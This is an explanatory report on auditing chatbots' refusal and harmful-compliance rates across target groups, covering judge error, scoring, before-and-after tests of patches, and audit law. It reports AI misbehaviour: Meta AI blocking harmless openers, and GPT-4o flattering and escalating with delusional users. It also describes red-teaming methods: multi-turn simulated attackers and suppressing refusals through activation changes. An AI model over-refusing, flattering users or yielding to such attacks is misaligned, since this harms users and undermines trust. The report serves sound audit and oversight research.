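The majority vote and the best single judge had the same overall accuracy, 90.5%. If the three judges' mistakes had been independent, the vote should have been right about 97% of the time. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports the same problem with panels of similar judges, where predictions that assumed independent errors were typically off by 8 or 9 points.

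The two judges that Al Hasan and Biswas used agreed almost perfectly on models' over-refusal rates (r = 0.990) but much less on harmful compliance (r = 0.356). They disagreed most about responses with disclaimers or indirect help. Judge errors distort results more when failures are rare. If 0.1% of responses are harmful and a judge wrongly flags 1% of the safe ones, the measured rate is about 1.1% and more than nine in ten flags are wrong. Differences between groups of a fraction of a percentage point could come entirely from false alarms.

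Some judges also refuse to grade certain responses. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a test of how well language models respect human rights, one judge's safety filter disproportionately refused to grade the bad responses, which left gaps in the data. If a judge did this more often for the groups it was most cautious about, the worst responses for those groups would be missing from the audit. People should label the responses that the judge refuses to grade.

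Human labels can also differ by group. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) compared a language model's labels with those of individual annotators. In one dataset, the model disagreed with Black annotators 38% of the time and with annotators from other ethnic groups 23% to 30% of the time, though two other datasets showed no such difference. An auditor who checks a judge against annotators from outside the target group may overestimate its accuracy.

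An auditor can check the whole scoring process by planting a gap of known size. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, did this in an audit of models' decisions about hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction for multiple testing. The audit detected the planted gaps and its estimates tracked their sizes, which suggests that the lack of significant results wasn't just due to an insensitive audit. For refusals, an auditor could give the judge responses that people have already labelled, first with the same share of harmful responses for two groups and then with shares that differ by 10 percentage points.

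### When success rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that comparing attack success rates requires not only matching goals, conditions and definitions of success, but also rates that accurately measure what they are meant to measure. Their argument is about comparing systems and attack methods, but it applies equally to comparing target groups.

The rates can fail this requirement even if the judge is equally accurate for both sides. In one of the paper's examples, attacks on two systems actually succeed 50% of the time, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. But it catches 90% of the harmful responses from the first system and wrongly flags 30% of the safe ones, compared with 76% and 16% for the second, so the measured success rates are 60% and 46%. Auditors should therefore report both kinds of error for each group, since overall accuracy can hide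 the difference.

How the auditor counts repeated tries can also create a gap, even if the rule is the same for both groups. Suppose 10% of the requests about group A always get a harmful response and the rest never do, while every request about group B gets one 10% of the time. With one try each, both groups have a 10% failure rate. If the auditor instead tries each request five times and counts a failure when any response is harmful, the rates become 10% for group A and 41% for group B. The one-try rate applies to users who ask once, and the five-try rate to users who keep trying.

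The prompts themselves may be mislabeled. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten supposedly harmful prompts about political activities from an existing study. They judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one prompt, while seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. If one group's "harmful" prompts included more borderline or acceptable prompts, a model could properly answer more of them and appear to protect that group less.

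### Adjusting for the mix of prompts

Al Hasan and Biswas's weighted average corrects overall refusal rates by giving every group the same mix of harmful and harmless prompts:

adjusted refusal rate = *H* × *r* + (1 − *H*) × *o*

Here *H* is the share of all test prompts that are harmful, and *r* and *o* are the group's own refusal rates for harmful and harmless prompts. The table applies the formula to the two invented systems from earlier. Groups A and B have equal numbers of prompts, so *H* is 65%.

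| | Harmful share | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | Raw refusal rate | Adjusted refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System 1, group A | 50% | 95% | 5% | 50% | 63.5% |
| System 1, group B | 80% | 95% | 5% | 77% | 63.5% |
| System 2, group A | 50% | 96% | 4% | 50% | 63.8% |
| System 2, group B | 80% | 60% | 10% | 50% | 42.5% |

The adjustment removes a false gap of 27 points for system 1. System 2's two raw rates are identical, but they differ by about 21 points after adjustment.

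In Al Hasan and Biswas's data, the adjustment changed a group's refusal rate by up to 1.16 points in Llama-3-8B and 2.16 in the European model Teuken. It has little effect when every group has a similar mix of prompts. It can't correct for differences within the harmful category, such as one group having more severe prompts.

The result depends on the choice of *H*. If only 10% of prompts were harmful, system 2's adjusted rates would be 13.2% for group A and 15.0% for group B, which reverses their order. Publishing *r* and *o* separately avoids this problem.

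### Why the largest gap is exaggerated

Suppose a chatbot refuses exactly 80% of harmful requests about each of 41 groups, and the auditor sends 100 independent prompts per group. Each measured rate has a standard error of 4 points. The highest and lowest of the 41 rates will typically be about 17 points apart, perhaps 71% and 88%. A report that named those two groups and quoted the gap would be reporting only chance variation.

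The exaggeration shrinks with more prompts, to about 5.5 points at 1,000 per group, and grows with the number of groups. At 800 prompts per group, chance alone would produce a range of about 3 points among five genders and 5 points among 21 nationalities. A model could therefore seem to treat nationalities less evenly than genders only because the test included more nationalities. Matched prompts usually reduce the effect because every group gets the same easy and hard templates.

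Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found the same upward bias in six measures of how much a model's performance varies between groups, including the range and the average distance from the mean. They recommend the variance because its bias has a simple formula:

corrected variance = observed variance − average squared standard error

In the example, the observed variance would be about 16 squared percentage points, and the correction subtracts about 16, leaving roughly zero. If the observed variance were 36, the corrected variance would be 20, so the true rates would have a standard deviation of about 4.5 points instead of the observed 6. When the corrected variance is negative, the auditor reports zero.

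Bootstrap intervals need a second correction. Each resample contains the chance variation of the original data plus more from the resampling, so the auditor has to subtract roughly twice as much. Lum and colleagues simulated a model that was equally accurate for 100 groups of 50 people, so the true variance between groups was zero. Over 1,000 runs, the intervals included zero 99.7% of the time with both corrections and never with only one or none.

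Correcting the intervals can change a conclusion. For a model that predicted people's incomes from census data, the uncorrected intervals indicated that its ability to identify high earners varied by race and by age. The corrected intervals for both differences included zero, so they did not establish a gap.

An auditor can estimate the largest gap by using half of the templates to find the best- and worst-protected groups, and the other half to measure the gap between them. The auditor can also shuffle the group labels within each template many times to see how large a range appears by chance. With about 2,000 prompts for each of 13 groups, chance would produce a range of only 3 or 4 points, far below the 42-point gap that Brito and colleagues reported. These methods don't remove judge error, so the auditor has to correct that first.

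### Scoring partial refusals

The treatment of partial refusals can create or remove a gap without any change in the responses. Consider these invented results, in which every partial refusal contains the harmful content along with a warning:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Full refusal | 70% | 70% |
| Partial refusal | 20% | 5% |
| Full compliance | 10% | 25% |

If the auditor counts partial refusals as refusals, group A looks 15 points better protected. If the auditor counts them as harmful compliance, both groups have a rate of 30% and the gap disappears. The second count is the better measure of protection, but the first is still informative because the model warned readers more often when the target was group A.

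In practice, the "partial refusal" category also includes responses that contain little or no harm. In one example from Khorramrouz and Levy's instructions to annotators, someone asks for an infographic on how Pakistanis damage the US economy. The model instead offers general steps and advises using credible sources and consulting an economist. The correct label is "partial refusal", the same as for the essay that repeated stereotypes about Canadians.

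People found partial refusals hard to label. The two annotators agreed on 97% of refusals and 79% of compliant responses, but only 49% of partial refusals. The models often labelled compliant responses as partial refusals. If they did this more for some groups, perhaps because responses about those groups contained more polite language, the compliance rates would show a false gap.

Scoring would be clearer if annotators answered two questions about every response: does it contain the harmful content, and does it include a refusal or warning? The answers to the first question give the harmful compliance rate, and the answers to the second show whether refusals and warnings varied by group. If annotators can't agree on the first question, the auditor can calculate the gap twice, counting the disputed responses first as harmful and then as safe.

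### Refusals as proof of fairness

Many bias tests ask a model to choose between groups and accept "cannot determine" as the fair answer. *Silenced Biases* (Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues, 2025) objects that this treats a refusal as evidence that the model has no preference. It cites an earlier finding that GPT-4 declined to choose in 98% of cases on BBQ, a widely used bias test.

Their own test has 4,800 questions about which of ten groups is most likely to fit a description. Some descriptions are flattering (a strong job candidate), some are damaging (a healthcare scammer), and some are neutral (a person who drinks water). They tested ten open-weight models, first normally and then after altering their internal activations to suppress refusals. The share of questions answered rose from 13% to 94% for Qwen-14B and from 20% to 100% for Llama-2-7B.

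All ten models' answers departed significantly from an even split. Llama-3.1-8B chose Americans as the strong job candidate about nine times as often as an even split would give, and Qwen-14B disproportionately linked Muslims with terrorism.

Suppressing refusals might have created these preferences rather than revealed them. Himelstein and colleagues checked this by measuring Llama-3.1-8B's bias scores on BBQ before and after suppression, and found them largely stable. The score for physical appearance, for example, moved from 15.5 to 15.1. This evidence is reassuring but indirect, since the model still declined 69% of the ambiguous questions.

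Chance also exaggerates their main measure, the difference between the most and least chosen of ten groups. The significance tests may overstate certainty too, because many answers are to repeated questions. Still, a ninefold preference is too large to dismiss as noise.

The implications for users are less clear. The questions force a choice that a sensible person would decline to make, and the unaltered models would mostly have refused to answer. Himelstein and colleagues suggest the hidden preferences could affect ordinary conversations but did not test this.

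A refusal protects the person targeted by a harmful request, and an audit should count it as protection. But auditors can't infer from it how the model would treat that person's group in a task it agreed to do, such as ranking job applicants. If a model refused every question about every group, an auditor would find no gaps and learn nothing about its preferences. Auditors testing for bias should therefore report each group's refusal rate, calculate bias only from the answers, and report how many answers there were.

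## Auditing a live product before and after a fix

An auditor has to test a product before and after a patch to find out whether the patch protected anyone besides the people who prompted it. Researchers have done this for face-analysis software. None of the refusal studies above did it by target group on a live product, though a 2026 Canadian audit of four chatbots included a partial version.

### Measuring spillover

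The auditor sends the same harmful requests about the publicized group and about other groups at both dates. Requests for an unrelated harm serve as a control, in case the company changed something else in the meantime, and harmless requests show whether the patch increased over-refusal. Suppose a company patches an image tool after people use it to undress women, and the audit finds these refusal rates:

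| Requests | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexualized edits of women | 20% | 90% | +70 points |
| Sexualized edits of men | 20% | 35% | +15 points |
| Forged documents (control) | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Harmless edits of either sex | 2% | 3% | +1 point |

The spillover is

(change for men − change in control) / (change for women − change in control)

which here is 15 / 70, or about 21%. Men gained about a fifth as much protection as women. With 200 independent requests per group at each date, the 95% interval runs from roughly 9% to 34%, so even a fairly large audit gives only a rough figure.

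Refusal rates can't exceed 100%, which can distort the estimate. If the tool had already refused 85% of the requests about men and the patch raised that to 100%, the increase would still be 15 points and the formula would still give 21%, even though the patch had removed every remaining failure for men. The auditor should therefore also report the share of failures removed for each group. In the original example, the patch removed 88% of failures for women (the failure rate fell from 80% to 10%) and 19% for men (from 80% to 65%).

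Companies often release several changes at once. If a new model arrived with the patch and refusals in the control rose by 10 points, subtracting that rise would make the spillover 5 / 60, or about 8%. This correction assumes that the new model raised refusals equally for every harm. It would also hide a real benefit to men if the patch itself made the tool more cautious about everything. It helps to use several controls and to publish the estimate with and without the correction.

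The worst problem is a missing baseline. If an auditor knows only that the tool now refuses 90% of the requests about women and 35% of those about men, they can't tell how much the fix spilled over to men. Men gained 15 points if their rate used to be 20%, gained nothing if it was 35%, and lost protection if it was 50%. Testers had no baseline after X restricted Grok in January 2026.

Nobody knows in advance which failure will make headlines, so auditors need a standing audit to have a baseline. It repeats a broad set of tests across many groups and harms, perhaps every month. Running several rounds before a patch also shows how much the rates vary when no one has announced a change.

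### The face-analysis precedent

In 2017, an audit called Gender Shades tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii that classified faces as male or female. All three products made the most errors on darker-skinned women. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) retested them in August 2018, after the results had become public, and added products from Amazon and Kairos. The table gives the difference between the highest and lowest error rates among four groups (darker- and lighter-skinned women and men).

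| Company | May 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Megvii | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| IBM | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5 points |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4 points |

All three named companies released new versions within seven months of the original audit, and their error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the original audit had not named, did worse than any of them in 2018. This suggests that publicly naming a company leads it to improve its product, but the evidence is incomplete. Nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so they may have improved just as much from a worse start.

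The ceiling problem appears here too. Error rates for lighter-skinned men fell by at most 0.3 points because the products already made hardly any mistakes on them.

Gender Shades published results for all four groups, so the companies knew about every weakness the retest measured. The retest therefore can't show whether a fix for publicized groups helps people the audit left out.

The retest should use the original scoring rule. When IBM ran its own version of the test, it reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, but it had counted only the results in which its software was at least 99% confident. The independent retest found an error rate of 17.0%.

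### The Canadian chatbot audit

*Online Harms AI Audit* (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, 2026) tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI in May and June 2026. It covered six of the seven harms in Bill C-34, a Canadian online safety bill: nonconsensual intimate images, cyberbullying of children, encouraging children to harm themselves, hatred, violence and terrorism. The researchers left out the seventh, child sexual abuse material, because of its legal status. For intimate images, they asked only for help making or sharing them, not for the images themselves.

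An AI model played a determined user in conversations of up to 20 turns, and a second model judged whether the chatbot had fully complied. The audit covered all four consumer apps and, for every company except Meta, the programming interface (API) through which other software can use the model. The simulated user pursued ten harmful objectives on each of these seven systems, three times in English and three times in French, which made 60 runs per system and 420 in all. The chatbots fully complied in 145 runs (35%).

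| Product | API | App |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 62% | 67% |
| ChatGPT | 62% | 38% |
| Claude | 2% | 7% |
| Meta AI | – | 5% |

Meta AI had a low rate, but it also blocked 87% of the conversations, often at a harmless opening message, and sometimes locked the account for 24 hours. Steel and colleagues did not measure over-refusal, so the table makes Meta AI look better than it would to an ordinary user.

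In their policy memo, Steel and colleagues overstate some of the differences. They write that Claude refused every version of the request, but Claude's app helped with intimate images in four of six runs. They also report a fortyfold gap between products, which seems to compare Gemini's app with Claude's API. The largest difference between the four apps is about thirteenfold.

The audit reports results by harm and language but not by target group. One of its two hatred objectives concerns an unspecified religious minority and the other an unspecified racial or ethnic minority. Each system had only 12 hatred runs, so splitting them by target would have left six runs per group, far too few to measure a gap.

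Google released a new Gemini model partway through the study, which allowed the closest thing to a before-and-after test. Steel and colleagues repeated all 60 API runs on the new model. Overall compliance rose only slightly, from 58% to 62%, but it fell from 10 of 12 runs to 4 of 12 on self-harm and rose from 1 of 6 to all 6 on cyberbullying.

These results show that a single control can be badly misleading. Suppose Google had patched self-harm and an auditor had used cyberbullying as the control. Compliance fell by 50 points for self-harm and rose by 83 for cyberbullying, so subtracting the control's change would make the patch look like an impossible 133-point improvement.

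The swings are uncertain, however. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives *p* ≈ 0.04 for self-harm and 0.015 for cyberbullying, and neither would pass a Bonferroni correction for six categories. Results also varied when the same objective was run repeatedly. In 27% of the combinations of system, language and objective, the chatbot complied in at least one run but not all. A single retest could therefore suggest a fix or a relapse when nothing had changed.

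The whole audit cost about $42 in API fees, not counting staff time or the computer that ran the simulated user. At that price, an ongoing audit could include many more runs per group. Checking the labels by hand would probably cost far more than the runs.

### When the app and the API differ

Most researchers test through the API because it is easier to automate, but the public uses the app, which may have extra filters, different instructions or a different model. In *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) sent 100 sensitive questions and statements to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 through both the API and the app in October 2025. Judges decided which answer in each pair was more "moderated", which could mean a refusal, a warning or a vaguer reply. The table shows how many of the 100 pairs each judge thought differed.

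| Judge | Gemini: app stricter | Gemini: API stricter | ChatGPT: app stricter | ChatGPT: API stricter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people, deciding together | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 18 | 9 | 18 | 13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42 | 6 | 78 | 5 |

All three judges' verdicts tend to support Lipphardt and colleagues' conclusion that the apps are consistently stricter than the APIs, but only Claude's show a statistically significant difference on McNemar's test. Claude agreed with the human annotators on only 14 of the 100 ChatGPT pairs. A separate classifier, which scored each answer individually, found Gemini's API stricter than its app. The study also sent each prompt to each app and API only once, so some differences may be ordinary variation between answers.

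Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, found clearer differences between the API and the app in another kind of behaviour. They held 56 long conversations with ChatGPT in which a simulated user showed signs of delusional or conspiratorial thinking. With GPT-4o, the API produced nearly twice as much flattery, escalation and other undesirable behaviour as the app. With GPT-5, the app was slightly worse. An auditor therefore can't predict the app's behaviour by applying a standard correction to API results.

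The app and the API may run different models. In the Canadian audit, ChatGPT's app mostly used GPT-5.3-mini, while the API test used GPT-5.3-chat, so the app's lower compliance rate could come from its filters or from the different model.

An audit of a consumer product should therefore test the app, even if only with a smaller sample, and use the same route before and after the patch. This can be slow, since Lipphardt and colleagues had to enter their prompts by hand after the websites blocked their automated browser. The auditor should also record the date, the type of account, the location and any model name the product displays.

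### Silent changes and held-back prompts

A model's behaviour can change while its name stays the same. Kirgis and colleagues compared their October 2025 results for GPT-5's API with an earlier benchmark's results from August, using the same 14 opening prompts. In August, undesirable behaviour outweighed desirable behaviour, such as challenging a false belief, by about ten to one. By October the ratio had roughly reversed. An auditor who used the August figures as the baseline for a patch in late October would have credited the patch with a change that had already happened. The last baseline round should be as close to the patch as possible.

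Companies may also tune a product to a published test. If an auditor releases 200 prompts, the developer can add them to the training data, and refusals of those prompts will rise even if no one is safer.

Held-back prompts can reveal whether a fix works mainly on the prompts an audit published. The auditor writes one large pool of prompts, splits it at random and publishes only one part. Both parts should have similar refusal rates at first. If the rate later reaches 90% on the published prompts but only 40% on the others, the fix has mostly failed to cover requests outside the published set.

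The test prompts don't stay secret once used, because the company may keep every prompt sent to a live product in its logs. An auditor can draw a new random batch from the pool for each round and not reuse it. Different batches add some chance variation, so each has to be larger than a set reused in every round would need to be.

Withholding some groups' results at first also helps measure spillover. If the auditor publishes the failures for women and men together, the company will probably fix both, and nobody will learn whether a fix for one would have helped the other. But withholding a serious failure leaves people exposed to it. A reasonable compromise is to retest soon after the patch and then immediately report every group's results to the company.

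### Who can require an audit

Outside researchers can test a public product without the company's help, but they can't make the company disclose when it changed a model or filter. Some governments now have stronger powers.

Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Skadden, notes that the similar laws in California and New York have no such requirement. The auditor will check whether the developer has met its obligations under the act, which mainly concern catastrophic risk. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as the bill stood before final passage, defines this as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The bill also lists what the auditor's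 report must contain, including any material failures to comply and an assessment of internal controls. The list does not include refusal rates, either overall or by group.

The European Commission has had broader powers under the EU's AI Act since August 2, 2026. It can evaluate general-purpose AI models to check compliance or investigate systemic risks, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluations, according to its *Article 92* page. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* adds that fines for noncompliance can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

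*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed rules. The European Commission can demand as much access as the company's own employees have, including to the model's weights. It can also make the company switch off logging of the tests, which would keep held-back prompts secret.

Neither Article 92 nor the regulation's rules on access and experts call for results by target group, but they don't prevent the Commission from asking its experts for them if the evaluation serves one of the two permitted purposes. However, Article 92 concerns models, and much of a user's protection may come from filters that exist only in the app.
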